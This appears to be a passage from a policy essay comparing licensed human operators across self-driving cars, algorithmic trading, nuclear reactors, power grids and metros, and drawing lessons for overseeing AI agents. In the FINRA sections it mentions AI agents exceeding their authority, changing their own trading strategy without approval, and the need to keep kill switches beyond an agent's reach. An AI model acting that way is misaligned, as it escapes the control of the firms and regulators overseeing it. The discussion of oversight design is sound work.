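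Ordinary owners have the same problem with driver assistance. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The agency later opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

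The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, rated the safeguards in 14 driver assistance systems in March 2024. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The institute also followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. As they learned when the attention reminders came, they looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often around those reminders. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it suggests that drivers can satisfy a monitoring system without paying much more attention to the road.

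### California's three permits

Before 2018, California allowed companies to test self-driving cars only with an approved driver. Permits for driverless testing became available in April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The DMV revised the rules in April 2026. A company must test with a driver and then without one before it can apply to open a driverless service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

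| Step | Who must be in the car | Public-road testing needed first | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver with a state permit | None | Tests under controlled conditions, $5 million of insurance or equivalent, and a safety case |
| Testing without a driver | Nobody | 50,000 miles with a test driver | An updated safety case, a link to remote staff and a plan for emergency services |
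| Public deployment | Nobody | 50,000 miles without a driver | The DMV must find no unreasonable risk |

The test driver is a licensed operator in the sense used for AI agents. The state issues a permit to each named driver. The driver must have held a driving licence for three years and have an almost clean record, with no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must teach the driver what its system can't do and how to recover from dangerous situations. This training is closer to the job than an ordinary driving test is, although the company designs and runs it.

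None of the steps sets a maximum crash or injury rate. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department approves public deployment if testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The 50,000 test miles are only a condition for applying. Most people drive that far without injuring anybody, so completing the distance shows little about how often an autonomous car will injure someone.

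The decision depends mainly on the safety case, in which the company argues from evidence that its system is acceptably safe. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks companies to say which standards and methods they used. This lets the DMV assess very different designs, but the public can't tell how safe a car has to be, and two companies with the same crash record could get different decisions.

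The DMV has also stopped collecting disengagement reports, which recorded every time a car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. It concluded that these reports were of little use for judging safety. Companies now report system failures, hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic. A company could lower its disengagement count by telling its drivers to intervene less, and an agreement rate for an AI agent has much the same weakness. The new reports are more relevant, but they give companies a reason to classify an intervention as a precaution instead of the result of a failure.

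According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, but only six had received one to test without. Permission is limited to particular places and conditions, so a company that wants to add a new area or type of road must apply again, with an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles.

The 2026 revision opened the same process to heavy trucks, but requires 500,000 miles at each testing stage, up to 400,000 of which can be driven in other states. Aurora and Kodiak, which are software partners of truck makers, received the first permits in August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers, had sued to overturn the rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). The union has jobs to protect, much as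 physicians do when they ask to stay involved.

### How Cruise lost its driverless permits

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A human driving the Cruise car might also have hit her, but would very probably have known not to move the car with somebody underneath it.

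Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, but that connection problems had probably interfered with playback. The employees at the meeting knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

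On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public deployment and driverless testing. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the suspension legally restored the operator requirement that the other permits had lifted.

Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days after the suspension and soon stopped its supervised cars too. It recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In April 2024 it began again in Phoenix with people doing all the driving. In May, nearly seven months after the suspension, it let the software drive there with safety drivers watching. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California.

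Federal authorities punished the concealment separately. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In a criminal case, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV suspended Cruise because of one terrible incident and its loss of trust in the company, not because of a crash rate. That was reasonable, since most of what it knew about Cruise's cars came from Cruise. A regulator that lets a company remove the licensed operator based on the company's own data needs access to the original records, because a company under investigation has an incentive to describe them favourably. The 2026 rules allow the DMV to demand information about specific incidents and to suspend a permit if a company fails to respond.

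### Waymo's crash record

The evidence for Waymo is much stronger than it ever was for Cruise. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and covers 56.7 million "rider-only" miles, meaning that no safety driver was in the car. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that this was the largest reduction among 11 groups of crash types. The same team's earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes of all kinds and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

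The researchers adjusted the human figures for the areas where Waymo drives and for unreported injury crashes. These adjustments are sensible but uncertain, and Waymo's employees chose them. An analysis of insurance claims avoids some of this uncertainty because people who want compensation have a reason to report a crash. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars can't fully explain Waymo's advantage. However, Waymo also took part in this research.

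Waymo has since reported driving 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025, and it passed 200 million in February 2026. It now claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Such large reductions are hard to explain away, and they justify letting Waymo replace the average driver on the streets where it operates. But neither comparison included the same cars with safety drivers, so the reductions don't show what a safety driver would add. Chen and Shladover (2024) included supervised cars in their comparison of crash rates in San Francisco. However, companies tend to put safety drivers in the cars whose software they trust least, so that comparison can't isolate the driver's effect either.

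The record also depends on where the cars drove. Kusano and colleagues studied driving on ordinary streets, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

### Human drivers return to the freeway

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after 13 incidents in freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It had paused freeway rides in May and began restoring them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

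Despite the correction, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and its driverless service continues on other streets.

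This was a much narrower step than the Cruise suspension, because the DMV required a human again on only one type of road and still allowed driverless operation where the safety record was good. It also acted before anybody was hurt, since Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Waiting for the crash rate to rise would have been a mistake, because a few cars driving among road workers would hardly change the statewide rate until one of them killed somebody.

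To get its freeway permission back, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and similar hazards. The DMV has not published a pass mark or a timetable. The episode also shows a weakness in counting test miles, because a car could complete 25,000 freeway miles and meet very few closures. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of the rare situations themselves.

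### Remote assistance

Driverless cars still have human support. California distinguishes between a remote driver, who can steer and brake from elsewhere, and a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal while the software drives.

Remote drivers need a state permit and must meet nearly the same standards as test drivers. Remote assistants need only a driving licence and the company's own training and certification. That difference makes sense if assistants have less influence than remote drivers. But an assistant who wrongly tells a car that a closed lane is open could cause a serious accident, and their employer sets the only test of their judgement.

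The DMV does not limit how many cars each remote assistant can oversee, but a company has to explain how it decides how many assistants should be available. It must also answer emergency services within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise a car. Cruise said in 2023 that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time.

An average like that is a poor guide to an emergency. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that staff answered late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A fixed ratio of operators to agents is unreliable because one fault can affect many agents at once, and here the cars' cautious programming made the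 problem worse.

Waymo's cars achieved their low crash rate with help from remote staff, so that rate would not justify removing the staff as well as the driver.

### Who holds the licence in Britain and Germany

In California, most of the responsibility has moved to the manufacturer, the state's term for the company that develops the driving system. Since July 2026 the police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). The company could lose its permit if its cars commit too many violations, whereas a human driver would risk a fine and points on a licence.

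Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibility for how a car drives itself from responsibility for overseeing the journey, though one company can hold both. If the car may need a human to take over, the person in charge must still be licensed and fit to drive, but the Act protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car has no such person, a licensed operating company must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

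The Act is also more specific than California's rules about what to compare the car with. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But the Act gives no crash rate for a careful and competent driver, so somebody will have to estimate one before the standard can be used to decide a close case.

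Germany has kept a licensed operator. Its 2021 law lets level 4 vehicles drive in approved areas if a "technical supervisor", who must be a person rather than a company, is available. An ordinance from 2022 requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, a driving licence and training on the vehicle. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every trip. When the vehicle can't handle a situation, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve or refuse. The supervisor must also switch the vehicle off when necessary.

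This arrangement uses human attention well, since the supervisor has to approve only the unusual cases in advance. The engineering requirement is harder to defend, because the job is mostly to understand a traffic scene quickly, and an experienced bus driver might do that better than a mechanical engineer. Germany could test this by showing both groups the same recorded scenes.

| Arrangement | Credential for a person | Permission for a company |
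|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (level 2) | Ordinary driving licence | No operating permit |
| California, testing with a driver | Driving licence and state test driver permit | Testing permit |
| California, driverless service | Driving licence for remote assistants, state permit for remote drivers | Deployment permit |
| Britain, nobody in charge in the car | Not set by the Act itself | Operating licence, and authorisation for the company responsible for the driving |
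| Germany, level 4 | Technical qualification, driving licence and training | Approval of the vehicle and its operating area |

International rules are moving towards checks on the manufacturer. In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, have a safety management system and monitor vehicles after they go into service. The draft covers vehicle approval, so each country would still decide whether anybody needs a licence to oversee the vehicles.

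## Automated trading: who has to be registered

Trading firms stopped having people approve each order because a person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, while a fast algorithm can read a price and send an order in less than a thousandth of that time.

US regulators now rely mainly on software that checks orders before they reach the market, but they still require some people to be licensed. Since 2017, the people chiefly responsible for developing a share-trading algorithm at a brokerage firm have had to pass the exam that human traders take.

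### Limits, kill switches and the market access rule

A firm sets limits in advance, and software rejects any order that is too large, too far from the market price or a duplicate of an earlier one. A kill switch cancels the firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones. The firm also tests each algorithm before using it, and staff supervise it while it trades. The staff can't judge each order, but they can notice if the firm is buying far more than it intended.

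The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made such limits compulsory with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010 and in effect since 2011. Before the rule, some brokers had let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. According to the legal news site Mondaq, brokers with direct access to a market need controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The broker generally has to manage these controls itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule makes the firm responsible and does not require a licensed person to watch the orders.

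### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest US share traders when its order-routing software failed on 1 August 2012. The software split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the market.

Knight had updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day and handled small investors' orders. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No other technician checked the work (Feldman, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*).

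On the eighth server, the setting still switched on Power Peg. That function was supposed to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. But Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as urgent alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

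Over the next 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 parent orders. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Its employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million and within a week needed a $400 million rescue from investors.

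In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed the ones it had. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Staff were supposed to spot excessive positions on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. Knight also had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check new code, and no adequate plan for responding to a failure. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

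### Whether a licensed operator would have stopped it

Nobody could have approved nearly 1,500 trades a second, but a supervisor with a kill switch could have limited the damage. The table shows how large Knight's unwanted positions would have been if somebody had stopped the router earlier, assuming the positions grew at a steady rate.

| Time until the router stops | Unwanted positions |
|---|---|
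| 1 second | About $2.5 million |
| 10 seconds | About $25 million |
| 1 minute | About $150 million |
| 5 minutes | About $740 million |
| 45 minutes (what happened) | About $6.65 billion |

At this rate, Knight passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Only software could have enforced that limit, but a person who stopped the router within a minute would still have prevented most of the damage. That person would have needed a clear alarm, a working switch and permission to use it without first finding the cause. Knight's staff were watching that morning, and they made the failure worse when they tried to repair it.

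The best time for a human to intervene was before trading began, when somebody assigned to read the error messages would have had almost an hour and a half to take the router out of service. A software engineer would probably have understood those messages better than a licensed trader. Knight's failure is therefore good evidence for automatic limits and for giving somebody the authority to stop the system, but weak evidence for requiring that person to hold a trading licence.

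### The exam for algorithm developers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight. The SEC approved FINRA's algorithm rule in April 2016, and it took effect on 30 January 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. The rule requires people at brokerage firms to register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares, options on shares, or preferred or convertible debt securities. Anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day must also register.

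These people must register as "Securities Traders", pass the Series 57 exam and take continuing education. The exam mostly tests trading rules. FINRA calls this "registration", but it is a licence in the sense used so far.

Under FINRA's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2016), a head trader who describes a strategy and a lead developer who runs the team that writes it must both register, but the junior programmers need not. Anyone who designs, codes and modifies an algorithm alone must also register. The definition of an algorithm includes a router that splits up orders, as Knight's did. It doesn't include software that can only recommend investments, not place orders.

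FINRA's main reason was that some developers might not know the law their software had to follow. It had seen algorithms flood markets with messages, trade with themselves and fail to mark short sales (sales of borrowed shares) correctly. When FINRA first asked for comments in 2015, it pointed out that a person who traded in the same way would have had to register. Developers, however, could argue that knowing the firm's legal duties was not their job.

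Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm, replied that the exam would drive good developers away from brokerage firms and could make markets less stable. It thought strong controls on the software, along with training and supervision of unregistered staff, would work better. Susquehanna had an interest in avoiding the requirement, but Knight's failure supports its point about controls. FINRA agreed that controls were critical but answered that an algorithm can work as intended and still break the law if its designers left out a legal requirement. The exam could plausibly prevent this kind of mistake, but it would have done much less for Knight. The rule doesn't cover staff who only integrate an algorithm into a firm's systems, so the technician who missed the eighth server would probably not have had to register.

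A trade association, the FIA Principal Traders Group, asked FINRA to accept other exams and to extend the rule to partly automated trading. FINRA declined both requests but said it might widen the rule after gaining experience with it.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, made two suggestions especially relevant to a transitional licence. He proposed focusing registration on the firms that could affect the market most, and running new rules as pilots or giving them an expiry date. FINRA replied that everyone doing the work should be qualified, and that regular reviews already keep the exam up to date. Those reviews can replace outdated questions, but they don't assess whether developers still need the exam.

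There is little evidence about whether the rule has worked. FINRA asked how many people it would cover and what compliance would cost, but received no estimates. FINRA described violations in its proposal but did not count how many came from developers' ignorance of the law. No regulator appears to have published a before-and-after comparison since. A regulator could make one by comparing firms whose lead developers were already registered before 2017 with firms whose developers had to take the exam. If violations fell more at the second group, the exam probably helped.

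The requirement is still in FINRA's rulebook, under *1220. Registration Categories*. FINRA's October 2026 policy agenda includes a plan to change continuing education but none to drop the developers' exam.

### Regulation AT and Europe's rules for firms

The Hedge Fund Journal's *New FINRA Registration Requirement for Algo Traders* describes FINRA's rule as one of several US initiatives that followed high-profile market disruptions. Another was Regulation AT, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of futures markets, proposed in 2015. It would have made more trading firms register and required order limits and algorithm testing, but it included no exam for developers.

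The most disputed part of the proposal was its first version's provision letting the CFTC inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena, which firms feared would leak their trade secrets. The CFTC softened this provision in 2016, then withdrew the whole proposal in 2020. It instead adopted broad principles that require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. The CFTC chose this approach because it preferred flexible rules, and it did not find that registration was useless.

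The European Union also puts the main duties on the firm. Since 2018, a firm that uses trading algorithms has had to notify its regulator, test the algorithms, limit their orders and be able to cancel every waiting order at once. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts arriving within five seconds of a problem. Knight took on about $12 million of unwanted positions every five seconds, on average. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update, but there is no EU-wide exam for that person. Britain also requires firms to certify every year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job, though the firms make that judgement themselves.

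| Rule | Who is responsible | Exam for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | The brokerage firm | None |
| FINRA algorithm rule | The firm, with named people leading the work | Series 57 |
| CFTC's Regulation AT (withdrawn) | Mainly the trading firm | None |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | The trading firm | None across the EU |

### What FINRA expects of AI agents

In January 2026 FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described how member firms were beginning to explore AI agents, including "trade execution agents" that analyse the market, develop strategies and carry out trades with varying amounts of human oversight. Ruppert, who leads FINRA's regulatory operations, warned in the post that agents may exceed their authority, make decisions that nobody can trace, or harm investors by pursuing a badly chosen goal. The post created no new requirements.

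FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 was similarly cautious. *GenAI: Continuing and Emerging Trends* suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can act. FINRA itself says that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. But an agent that places orders gives a firm much more to supervise than one that summarises documents.

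The report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The safeguards FINRA suggests include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems that trade, make payments or change accounts. A firm that followed this last suggestion could let an agent propose a trade but not place it. That is stricter than FINRA's treatment of ordinary trading algorithms, which place orders themselves. The caution is reasonable because an agent can stray beyond its task in ways that a conventional algorithm usually can't. But the restriction is only a suggestion, so a firm may still let an agent trade.

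### When an agent changes its own strategy

FINRA's algorithm rule already requires a licensed person for significant modifications. Any code change that affects the logic of the strategy generally counts as significant. Switching to a different benchmark index would normally count, while switching to a different supplier of price data would not.

An AI agent can't register, because FINRA registers only people. If an agent rewrites its trading code and starts using it without a registered person in charge of the change, the firm has probably broken the rule. The firm could comply by having a registered developer direct the agent's work and approve the new version. The agent would then be roughly like a junior programmer, who doesn't need a licence. But FINRA exempts junior programmers partly because it expects the lead developer's knowledge to influence how they work. That is a weaker assurance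 with an agent, which can write code much faster than the developer can read it.

When a brokerage firm buys an agent whose algorithm an outside company designed entirely by itself, FINRA's rule doesn't require that company's developers to register. The firm remains responsible for what the agent does, and the person who monitors it must be registered. But that person may know trading law well and still have little idea why the agent changed its behaviour.

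The registration requirement is less clear when an agent changes strategy without any change to its code. An agent built on a language model might read the news and switch from trading on small price differences to betting on a company's profits. Because FINRA's definition refers to code, this switch may not count as a modification, even though the firm now faces very different risks. In October 2026, FINRA was still gathering views for its guidance on AI. In the meantime, Rule 3110 requires the firm to supervise its business, and the market access rule requires limits on the agent's orders.

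The best solution would be to define which strategies the agent may use and require a registered person's approval before it adopts any other, even if its code doesn't change. Unlike single orders, strategy changes can wait for approval. A developer can spend hours testing each change if the agent proposes two a day, but if it proposes 200, the developer has less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day, and approval would soon become a formality. The firm should therefore limit how often the agent may change strategy, and keep the order limits and the kill switch where the agent can't alter them. It should also check that every server is running the version the developer approved, which Knight failed to do.

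## Reactors, power grids and trains: licensed operators in infrastructure

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a rule that allows a lighter operator licence at some new reactors, because they should stay safe even if nobody does anything. The commission bases its decision on analysis of each design, so a plant can qualify before it has ever run. Securities regulators rely on software limits for a different reason, which is that people are too slow to check each order.

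### How a reactor operator earns a licence

At a conventional US plant, only people with an NRC licence may work the controls that change the reactor's power. A reactor operator works the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators.

Candidates complete a training programme and a medical examination, and make at least five significant changes to the chain reaction on the plant or a simulator. They then take a written exam and an operating test, much of it on a simulator of their own plant. The NRC administers and grades both. The licence covers only the plant it names and lasts six years, during which operators must pass a written exam every two years and an operating test every year. Anyone who fails has to retrain and pass before returning to duty.

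The NRC also requires a plant with one reactor running to have at least two senior operators and two reactor operators on each shift. A senior operator must always be in the control room, with another licensed person at the controls.

Licensed operators can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much. The NRC responded by requiring plants to add an engineer to each shift to help diagnose unusual events.

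### Reactors that stay safe without human action

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because material in the fuel is still decaying. The heat is about 6% of full power at first, 1% after an hour and less than 0.5% after a day. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, which usually has to be removed with pumps. In a 10-megawatt microreactor it is 100 kilowatts, which the reactor vessel may be able to lose to its surroundings without pumps, electricity or an operator. Engineers can calculate the most heat the fuel will produce and the least the vessel will lose, then test the calculation.

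The NRC's new framework, Part 53, makes this kind of argument a route to a lighter operator licence. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to ANS, the American Nuclear Society, and companies can still choose the older rules. Under the final text, eCFR's *Part 53* (2026), a plant qualifies if the NRC finds that its design meets five conditions:

1. The plant stays within its safety limits during accidents without relying on human action.
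2. A systematic risk assessment reaches the same conclusion for the other events it covers.
3. No function needed for safety depends on a person.
4. No credible human error can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure would credibly require someone to operate them by hand.
5. The backup layers of protection are adequate without any important human action.

The fourth condition is especially demanding because it covers wrong actions as well as inaction. A plant whose operators could switch off essential cooling, as at Three Mile Island, would not meet it.

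The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted plants to qualify if they could manage without people for 72 hours. The NRC (2026) rejected this in its replies to public comments because a plant has to reach a safe final state without help. The NRC was right, since a plant that needs help after 72 hours still depends on people being able to reach it.

### What the lighter licence keeps

At a qualifying plant, the rule licenses anyone who holds an operating job and has completed the company's training and exams, so operators don't apply to the NRC individually.

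| | Conventional plant | Part 53, ordinary licence | Part 53, lighter licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the first exam | The NRC | The NRC, or the company if the NRC agrees | The company, under a programme the NRC approved |
| Repeat exams | Written every two years, operating test every year | At least every two years | At intervals the NRC approved |
| Medical examination | Every two years | Every two years | None required by the operator licensing rules |
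| Expiry | Six years | Six years | When the person leaves the job |
| Crew size | Fixed minimum | Set in a plan the NRC approved | Set in a plan the NRC approved |

The NRC estimated that the lighter licence would save a plant about $2 million. The agency can still suspend an individual's licence, and each company must report its operators' names every year.

Licensed staff must still monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are. An engineer or scientist must also be available, possibly from another site, for problems that training and procedures don't cover.

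One commenter wanted companies to certify their own operators. The NRC replied that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing them. The NRC therefore keeps the licence partly because of the statute and partly because it considers these operators important for safety. Keeping someone who can stop the reactor is still sensible in case the analysis is wrong, although a person with almost nothing to do may be slow to notice a problem.

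### Remote and autonomous reactors

Part 53 does not require operators to be at the plant. One person can be licensed for comparable reactors at several sites if the same company holds the plant licences. A reactor may also change its output automatically in response to outside signals, as long as an automatic system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. The NRC still requires ordinary licensed operators for any plant whose safety depends on them, however automated the plant is.

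The NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a separate rule for microreactors and similar designs, would let companies apply to operate them remotely or autonomously. It could allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet, according to POWER Magazine. Eligibility would depend on design features rather than a power limit, according to NRC slides.

Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the presidential order that also prompted Part 57. The completed rule lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors.

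Practical experience with remote control of reactors is limited. According to Patel (2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*), engineers at Purdue University have adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States.

### Whether an AI agent could qualify by design

A design-based exit needs a thorough list of what could go wrong, well-understood laws that limit the consequences, and tests of the calculations. The company must also make sure that later changes don't invalidate the analysis.

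An AI agent built on a language model can't meet these requirements by itself. Its developers know its structure and can read every number in it, but they can't work out from those numbers what it will prescribe for an unfamiliar patient. An update may also change its behaviour in ways they didn't intend. Testing gives an estimate of how often the agent errs, but doesn't prove that a dangerous action is impossible.

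The NRC is cautious even about ordinary software. A commenter asked it to list "digital software/controls" among the ways to meet the fourth condition, and it refused because the condition requires highly robust protection against human error. But it also says in the same document that companies may meet the conditions through automation. Most plausibly, software can count only if the company shows that the particular system is robust enough.

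A regulator could still use the NRC's method to test the limits around an AI agent. The method, set out in Part 53, is to assume that the human operator will make mistakes and check whether the plant would stay safe anyway, without trying to predict what the operator will do. A regulator could likewise assume that the agent takes the worst action available to it, and check whether something outside the agent would prevent serious harm.

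For example, a bank could refuse any payments by a purchasing agent above a total of $500 a day, so the company couldn't lose more than that through those payments. The regulator also has to consider many agents failing together, since 1,000 of them could lose $500,000 in a day. If the company can afford that loss, it doesn't need a licensed operator to approve purchases.

Such limits work less well for prescriptions. Software could block a tenfold overdose of apixaban, but a normal dose can also be dangerous for a patient who is bleeding, and the software can't block that order unless the bleeding is recorded in the data it checks. Where the danger depends on facts that the limits don't cover, the regulator needs evidence of how the agent performs before it stops requiring an operator.

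### Certified operators in grid control rooms

Power grids already combine automatic protection with human judgement. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, requires certified operators in the control rooms that balance supply and demand and direct the transmission network. Operators must pass an exam to earn the certificate, which lasts three years, and take continuing education to keep it. The certificate amounts to a licence, because an uncertified trainee may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator.

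Much of the fastest work on a power grid happens without human operators. Protective relays detect a short circuit and signal breakers to disconnect the line, often within a tenth of a second. Software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds. If the grid's frequency falls too far, relays cut off some customers to prevent a wider collapse. Operators plan maintenance, decide how to reroute power and restore the system after a failure.

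Operators can act only if they know what is happening. Before the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour. More operators relying on the same alarms would probably not have helped much, but an independent check that the alarms were working could have.

Trials of AI in control rooms have been cautious. In July 2025 California's grid operator announced a pilot of generative AI software that analyses reports of equipment outages. The software saves staff reading time, but staff still make the switching decisions. NERC's staffing standard has no exemption for AI agents. An agent that proposes switching plans could work somewhat like a trainee, with a certified operator approving each plan. However, NERC wrote its supervision rule for people and would need to decide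 how it applies to software.

### Driverless metros

Metros have the longest record of carrying passengers without a driver. Lille in France opened a driverless line in 1983, and in 2012 Paris finished converting its oldest line, which dates from 1900.

Several systems replace the driver. Signalling software tracks every train and calculates how far each can safely go. The distance a train needs to stop is

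D = v × t + v² / (2 × a) + m

where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes, a its rate of braking and m a safety margin. At 20 metres per second, with a two-second delay and braking of 0.8 metres per second squared, the train needs 290 metres plus the margin. If the track ahead isn't clear for that distance, the system slows or stops the train. A driver in a curved tunnel might see only 100 metres ahead, so even a train with a driver depends on signals.

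Platform doors keep people off the track, and some lines without doors use sensors to detect people or objects on it. Control-room staff watch the line, talk to passengers and send people to deal with breakdowns. These lines therefore no longer require an operator in the cab, but the company still employs people to supervise the trains.

The safety evidence is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of removing the driver. Chung and colleagues estimated in 2016 that platform doors cut fatal suicides in Seoul's subway by 89%. The trains there still had drivers, so a metro can get this benefit without removing them. Driverless lines also tend to be newer, so a simple comparison of accident rates is misleading.

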